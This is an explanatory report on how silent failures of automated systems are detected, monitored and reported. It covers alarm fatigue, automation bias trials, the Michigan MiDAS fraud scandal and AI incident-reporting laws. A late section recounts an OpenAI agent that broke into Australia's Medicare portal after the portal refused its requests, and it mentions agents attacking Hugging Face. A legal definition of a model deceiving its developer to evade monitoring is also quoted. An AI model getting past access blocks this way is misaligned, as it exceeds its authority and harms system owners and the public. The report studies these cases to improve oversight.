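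| Red | Laboratory results reach the wrong patients | Doctor on call | 15 minutes | Deputy; after 30 minutes, software hides the scores |

If the owner and the deputy each answer nine alarms out of ten in time, and their failures to answer are independent, both will miss about one alarm in 100. For a red alarm, the hospital also needs a default action that takes effect without anyone having to decide.

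Hiding the scores is safe only if the wards have a fallback, such as a nurse checking vital signs at fixed times. The wards also need a message that the score is off, because a nurse could take an empty field to mean the patient is not at risk. It makes sense to let anyone on call pause the score without asking permission, but to restart it only when the owner has evidence the fault is gone. If the fault affects one ward, the hospital can pause the score there and keep it running elsewhere. An agency that reclaims money from people can stop collections first and keep paying benefits while it investigates.

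The record of an alarm should state when it came, who answered, what that person saw, what they decided and why. A decision to do nothing also needs a recorded reason, because otherwise nobody can later tell it from an ignored alarm.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company runs 1,000 checks a day and 1 percent of them concern a real failure. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and false alarms on 5 percent of the sound cases, it gets 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 9 of 58 alarms are real. At ten minutes each, they take almost ten hours to investigate. A second check with the same error rates can reduce this, if its errors are independent of the first one's:

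| Alarm rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 49.5 | 15% | 1 |
| Both checks must agree | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% | 1.9 |
| Either check is enough | 9.9 | 96.5 | 9% | 0.1 |

Requiring both checks to agree cuts the work to less than two hours a day, but it almost doubles the number of missed failures. The benefit also shrinks if the same harmless event sets off both checks. If a flu wave causes half of the first check's false alarms and always triggers the second check too, about 26 false alarms remain, and only 24 percent of alarms are real. The second check should therefore use different evidence. For example, a drift test could run first, and a person could then compare some outputs with the right answers. For red alarms, staff should pause the system without waiting for confirmation.

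When failures are rare, only a tiny share of alarms may be real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large computer security operation, where about one alert in 10,000 involved a real attack.

### Alarm fatigue

People who get mostly false alarms gradually stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites estimates that 85 to 99.4 percent of alarms in clinical settings are invalid. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76 percent of the doctors surveyed found alerts helpful, but 81 percent felt overwhelmed by their number and 55 percent admitted to dismissing alerts unread.

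Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how staff responded to alarms instead of asking them. They recorded 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish emergency departments, one every 30 seconds at the two busier ones. The median time until someone confirmed an alarm was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for minor ones, though confirming an alarm proves only that someone noticed it. They estimated that 120 additional alarms an hour would delay the response to minor alarms by about 25 seconds and to severe alarms by about one second. The staff apparently coped by letting minor alarms wait, which is an argument for giving alarms severity levels.

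The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that nobody acts on. The prescription survey team removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts had probably achieved little, although a study that measured only prescribing can't rule out that one of them would have protected a patient. An operator can also cut the false alarms that come from running many drift tests at once.

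Training has produced mixed results. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* found that nurses with a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group. Their response times also improved, but only in a before-and-after comparison, so other changes on the wards could explain the improvement. Response times didn't improve in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a before-and-after study of two intensive care units.

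The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists other remedies that have worked only in single-site studies. They include alert tiers, a required reason for overriding severe alerts, and software that learns which alerts a doctor ignores and suppresses them. Such software is risky when failures are rare, because a doctor may ignore a type of alarm that is false 19 times out of 20, and the software would then suppress the real alarms along with the false ones.

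### Accepting a wrong answer from a machine

Staff can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A hospital with a failing risk score has to expect both.

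*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent interval of 8 to 20. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points, before adjustment.

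Automation bias may not explain all of this loss. The control group had correct advice on every case, so a doctor who ignored ChatGPT might also have scored below that group. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone had the right answer and gave it up for the machine's wrong one.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger losses in accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

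Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot's assessment had been wrong.

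Some changes to the interface help. In the trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its six recommendations were wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested all the additions together, so it can't show which one helped. A traffic light of this kind would also turn green if the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

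*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on a machine if they have to decide before they see its answer. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task, but they can also increase it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The hospital should therefore make rejecting a score as quick as accepting it, and show the latest laboratory values beside the score so that a nurse can see if one is missing.

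### What a monitoring display should show

The people who watch the monitor can also over-trust it. Suppose the hospital's dashboard shows a green light whenever 15 to 25 percent of the patients with a stated risk near 20 percent went to intensive care. In June, a broken link means the program receives only 30 outcomes instead of about 400. Six of those 30 patients, or 20 percent, went to intensive care, so the light is green. If the link broke completely, a program that counts errors would find none, and its light would be green too.

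A better display for the same day would contain these lines:

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Went to intensive care | 20% (95% interval: 8–39%) |
| Cases checked | 30 of about 400 |
| Missing data | No outcomes from 11 of 12 wards since 2 June |
| Groups | Over 80: 4 of 9 (14–79%); younger: 2 of 21 (1–30%) |
| Alarm last tested | 4 March; doctor on call answered after 9 minutes |

The light should be green only if the whole interval lies within the limits. With 400 cases and the same 20 percent, the interval would be about 16 to 24 percent, and green would be justified. With 30 cases, the light should be grey for "unknown". If it stays grey for longer than the hospital has agreed, it should trigger a separate alarm. Operators often leave the uncertainty out. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that recording uncertainty is extremely important but that people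 ignore it.

The hospital can test the alarm by deliberately introducing a fault in a test copy of the system and checking whether the right person's phone rings. Checking only the statistics would not reveal that the alarm calls someone who no longer works there. The monitor can also send a short signal every hour to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the signal stops.

### Complaints and appeals

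Complaints can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. For example, users noticed Claude's decline before Anthropic's tests detected it. But some people don't know where to report a problem. Participants in Rao and colleagues' study expected that people would ignore automatic surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. Complaints may fall because the service has improved, or because the complaint form is broken.

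Appeals are stronger evidence because somebody examines the case and labels the system's decision right or wrong. These labels don't come from a random sample, so the share of successful appeals isn't the system's error rate, but a high share is a good reason to check other decisions.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The agency wanted to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, according to Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. MiDAS could find a person guilty of fraud without human review, and the penalty was 400 percent of the disputed amount. People had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take money from their wages and tax refunds (Michigan Public, 2016). Some learned of the accusation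 too late, including Jason Doss of Detroit, who said he found out from a reduced pay cheque in March 2015 (Manchester Mirror, *Appeals court*, 2019). His case seemed to concern benefits that he had already won on appeal.

Fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, and the agency's income from penalties rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency took the extra cases as proof that MiDAS was finding fraud the old system had missed. Lawyers saw many more appeals, and many of the accusations failed. In July 2015, Steve Gray, director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project, told Michigan Public (2015) that he had noticed the increase around the time the new system started. That month, 23,000 unemployment hearings were waiting for a judge, according to FOX 17 (2015).

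Warnings also came from insiders who had no power to stop the system, but the managers who could have stopped it defended it. Charette writes that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings even though 64 percent of fraud claims were under review or had been overturned on appeal. According to *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*, a Detroit Free Press report, the administrative law judges were among the first to raise the alarm. Agency managers complained about them to a senior official, who put pressure on the most critical judges.

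The agency ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. It then reviewed all the findings that people hadn't appealed, and published the results in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

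About 44,000 of 62,784 cases, or 70 percent, were reversed. Including appealed cases, 49,910 people had been accused of fraud. Many accounts give an error rate of 93 percent, which comes from an initial review, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone, so MiDAS had treated honest mistakes as fraud.

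The 44 percent could be a sign of automation bias among the investigators. But the computer may have referred a different kind of case to them, so the two rates don't show how much their review helped.

People had settled only 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7 percent of the total. The agency could have learned much more from a small random sample. In a sample of 50 decisions that the computer had made alone, the later reviewers would have reversed about 42.

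Compensation took much longer. A federal lawsuit ended in early 2017 with an agreement that the agency would notify accused people and give them time to respond. An appeals court rejected a 2015 class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2017 because the claims had come too late. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs were entitled to money (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000. The settlement excluded people whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015. Carr adds that some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and that neither the agency nor the state could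 produce evidence for the accusations.

From 2016, Australia's automated benefit-debt scheme, Robodebt, sent out tens of thousands of letters. According to Charette, more than 20 percent of them were mistaken or demanded far too much, while the government insisted that the scheme worked as intended.

### Matching complaints to changes

In Michigan, an outside advocate connected the complaints with the new system by noticing when they began. An operator can do this routinely:

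1. Staff attach the case number of the disputed decision to each complaint, which leads them to the version, settings and inputs in the log.
2. They count complaints by the date of the decision, not the date when the complaint arrived. Doss might have complained in 2015 about a much older decision.
3. They divide by the number of decisions, so that a busy week doesn't look like a bad one.
4. They mark every change on the same chart, including new prompts, data feeds, letters to customers and versions of the complaint form.
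5. They compare cases that the change affected with cases from the same weeks that it didn't. If complaints rise in both groups, the cause is probably something else, such as a price increase.
6. They send an unexplained rise to the person who owns the system's other alarms, with the same deadline.

Suppose the phone company normally gets four complaints a week about wrong answers from its chatbot. If it sets an alarm to go off at ten complaints in a week, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If a new prompt doubles the average to eight complaints a week, the count will reach ten in 28 percent of weeks, so the alarm will take three to four weeks on average. Reading the complaints can be faster. If three customers have described the same wrong refund rule since Tuesday's update, that is reason enough to check the update.

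If the old prompt is still available, the company can use it for a random half of its customers and see whether they complain less than the other half. It should compare the two halves after the same number of days, because people who received a wrong answer yesterday may not have noticed it yet.

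## Reporting failures to regulators

A regulator can learn of a failure when the provider or operator reports it, an auditor finds it, or an outsider complains. In Michigan, lawyers and judges saw the fraud accusations fail on appeal while the agency still considered the rise in cases a success.

Most reporting laws rely on the company to report failures, and silent failures tend to go unreported. The deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, and nobody is aware of a silent failure. Suppose the hospital's risk score is low for a patient who dies that night. The doctors see a very sick patient who got worse. Even if one of them suspects the score, a single case can't show that the software has failed, because a sound model also misses some patients. Someone has to compare many cases to detect the failure.

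Most of these laws also define reportable incidents as only those that have done serious harm, so a company may know exactly what went wrong and still not have to report it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These systems must record events automatically, and providers and operators must keep the logs for at least six months. That may not be long enough. The hospital in the earlier example had to keep its records for eight months with quarterly audits and 17 months with yearly ones. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. This duty matters most for silent failures, because the provider has to look for problems before anyone has complained.

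The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It delayed the duties until December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale.

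An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the operator becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

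The provider is allowed to submit an incomplete first report. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to repair a fault quickly should therefore first store a copy of the faulty version with its settings and logs. For medical devices, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so harm to a patient's health falls under the separate rules for devices.

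The Commission had until August 2, 2025 to explain how companies should apply these rules. It issued draft guidance on September 26, 2025, with a template for reports, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents*.

Separate rules have applied since August 2, 2025 to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A phone company that only rents such a model does not have this duty.

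### Three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, in a version the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day.

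| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days after awareness, or 10 or 2 | National market surveillance authority | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | August 2, 2025 |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
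| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | January 1, 2027 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

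The three laws define a critical safety incident in practically the same words. It can be any of these:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" results in harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
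- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can happen without death, injury or damage. Most of the failures in the earlier sections would not qualify. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, but worse help with programming isn't a critical safety incident.

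In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents. The responsible offices must review developers' reports but can ignore those from the public. For silent failures, this priority should be reversed, since outsiders may be the only people who have noticed.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists New York's maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

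### Audits required by law

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

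The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess its internal controls and explain the audit's methods. It need not give the audit's sensitivity. The audit covers compliance with only one section of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The duty to report incidents is in another section. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies incidents, so an auditor may examine that process, but a developer could fully follow a weak framework and still miss most failures.

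An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law doesn't include that requirement.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers, rather than developers, to get a yearly bias audit of any automated tool they use to select staff and to publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so it would miss a tool that began to reject good applicants from every group equally.

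### Sector rules and voluntary promises

Banks and hospitals have older regulators of their own. US makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. US bank regulators issued guidance on model risk in April 2026, but it leaves out generative and agentic AI, so a bank could apply it to a credit model but not to a generative AI chatbot. India has published only draft guidance on model risk.

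President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

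Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, has a separate statistics portal where researchers look up aggregated data. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, and someone had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the portal normally, then broke in after the portal blocked its access to some information.

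Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time, so the access is dated June 19, when it was still June 18 in the US.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
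| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The government tells the public | 97 |
| October 6 | A hearing takes place | 109 |
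| November 23 | The responsible minister tables the documents in parliament | 157 |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The government also called the impact minor. But these statements are based largely on OpenAI's own review, which the agency checked against its logs.

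Neither side noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Without that much more visible failure, OpenAI might not have looked. The Australian portal had initially refused the agent's requests, so checking the logs for refusals followed by a successful request might have revealed the break-in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry would examine why its systems had not detected the breach.

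OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Its email arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address where the public can report security problems. The agency's staff read it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They rated the incident low-impact, and according to a briefing for the minister, it had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute learned of the incident after one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

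A strict reporting law would have shortened only part of this delay. Under a 72-hour limit starting on August 12, the email would have arrived by August 15, 26 days earlier. A 15-day limit would have brought it two weeks earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before August 12, when OpenAI either didn't know about the incident or hadn't recorded it. On the published facts, none of the three US state laws would have required a report, because nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way those laws describe.

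Australia had no dedicated AI safety law at the time. The affair has strengthened the government's case for introducing one in 2027.

### What the number of reports can show

The new state laws haven't produced figures yet. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office has to do the same from January 2028, and the Illinois agency by January 2029. The offices will remove names and combine the cases in these summaries.

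Counts of reported failures will be hard to interpret. Suppose the same software fails ten times a year at each of two hospitals. The first monitors it closely and finds and reports eight failures, while the second finds and reports one. A regulator who went by the number of reports would investigate the first hospital, although the second is more dangerous because it misses nine failures a year.

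The regulator could correct for this if it knew what share of failures each hospital's monitoring detected. If tests had shown that the first hospital detected 80 percent of planted faults and the second 10 percent, the regulator would estimate 8/0.8 = 10 failures at the first and 1/0.1 = 10 at the second. An estimate from a single report is very rough, but it would at least keep the regulator from assuming that few reports mean few failures.

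The FDA's public database of device reports, MAUDE, doesn't record how many patients each device was used on, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Someone also has to suspect the device before they report it, which is much more likely when an infusion pump stops than when a risk score is too low.

### What a usable report contains

California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. That may be enough for a theft of model weights, but a silent failure has no single date, and anyone checking another system for the same fault needs more detail.

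Suppose a software update makes the scales on two of the hospital's wards send pounds instead of kilograms. The model treats low weight as a sign of risk, so the error lowers the patients' scores. A useful report could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Risk score 4.2 with an alert threshold of 20%; scale software 7.1 |
| Onset | May 4, 10 p.m., with the update of the scale software |
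| Detection | June 1, 9 a.m. |
| How staff found it | A monthly drift test flagged the recorded weights; no ward had complained |
| Cases exposed | 210 patients with scores based on a wrong weight |
| Cases affected | 14 patients without an alert that the right weight would have triggered |
| Cases harmed | 5 of the 14 went to intensive care; reviewers think an earlier alert might have helped 2 |
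| Action | Staff hid the scores on June 1 and corrected the scales on June 2 |
| Still unknown | What happened to 30 patients who moved elsewhere; whether other hospitals have the same fault |

The hospital can identify the 14 missed alerts because it stored the inputs and the model version. It corrects the weights, runs the same version again and compares the scores.

A report that covered only harm would mention two patients, and a reader might conclude that the fault hardly mattered. Reporting exposure as well shows that one in 15 patients missed an alert. If ten other hospitals installed the same update and each had 210 patients on the affected wards, about 140 more patients would have missed one at the same rate. The provider can warn those hospitals the same day, before anyone has reviewed outcomes there.

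The dates also show that the fault ran for four weeks. A monthly test can leave a fault undiscovered for that long, so a weekly test would probably have caught it sooner. If the report gave only June 1 as the date of the incident, nobody would look at the patients from May.

The last row lets the hospital report early without sounding more certain than it is. On June 1 the hospital knows the version, the onset and perhaps the number of exposed patients. It can send these and add its findings on harm weeks later, when the reviewers have finished. If it waited to send a complete report, the other hospitals would go on using wrong weights.

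### Should companies have to report more?

A wider duty could cover confirmed failures that exposed many people, even if no one can prove harm. The main argument for it is that companies could learn from each other's failures. Suppose 50 hospitals use a model with the same hidden fault, and each has a 5 percent chance of noticing it in any month. A hospital on its own would take 20 months on average to notice it. But if the hospitals look independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 notices in the first month is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. If that hospital has to report the fault and someone passes the warning on, the other 49 don't have to discover it themselves.

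Current state laws do little to pass warnings on. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The offices that receive the reports may share them with other parts of government, but other developers and operators may see only the yearly summary. An anonymised entry such as "input error in a clinical model" would be too vague for a hospital to know that it should check its scales.

Companies object to the burden of reporting, which is reasonable if the trigger is too broad. Drift detectors often raise alarms about harmless changes. If 1,000 operators each sent the regulator ten false alarms a year, and each alarm took an hour to read, the regulator would need about six full-time staff just to dismiss them. Those staff would then suffer from alarm fatigue, as staff on hospital wards do. Operators should therefore have to report a failure only once someone has confirmed it and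 a minimum number of people have been exposed to it.

A frontier developer that operates in all three states has to report the same incident to three sets of officials, and in practice it will have to meet the 72-hour limit. The laws let each state reduce this duplication by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule.

Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a report may help an injured patient sue, and a company that expects this may prefer not to investigate. A deadline that starts when the company becomes aware of a failure makes this worse, because the company can avoid the deadline by not looking. New York and Illinois start the clock once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. The developer can't gain time by postponing its formal conclusion, but the clock still doesn't start until it has learned the facts. The EU requires monitoring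 as well as reporting, which seems better suited to silent failures. Lawmakers could also keep the report out of court while leaving patients free to use the underlying records.

Reports can also help attackers. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a way into the portal that stayed open for another five days, so publishing it on September 10 would have been a mistake. But this risk justifies secrecy only until someone fixes the vulnerability. After September 15, the government had other reasons to want control over the news, such as preparing its ministers. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

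Objections about security and lawsuits apply much more strongly to immediate publication than to a confidential report to a regulator. A reasonable compromise would be a short confidential notice within days, a warning to other operators as soon as it is safe, and a public account after the repair.

### Protecting staff who report

Engineers and reviewers often know about a failure before their company admits it, and sometimes the company never does. If these employees fear losing their jobs for reporting it, a regulator will have to wait for outsiders to notice the failure.

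Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report on the investigation every month, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except that no officer or director is shown accusations against themselves.

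In court, the employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden on the developer matters because a company can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law includes confidential channels and protection for employees. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection.

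SB 53 protects employees who report to authorities or responsible colleagues, but not those who go to newspapers, and it requires them to have reasonable cause to believe what they report. These conditions limit two risks that may worry employers, that staff will leak trade secrets or raise the alarm over a misunderstanding. The protection has to cover employees who meet this standard but turn out to be wrong, because one person can rarely prove a silent failure without data that only the company holds.

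The protection is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who finds that a bug has been spoiling medical answers for weeks would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't cover the hospital's data scientist, because the hospital doesn't train frontier models.

An operator can adopt similar rules without waiting for a law. The most important one is that staff can report to someone outside their own line of management, because those who raise criticisms can come under pressure, as Michigan's critical judges did.
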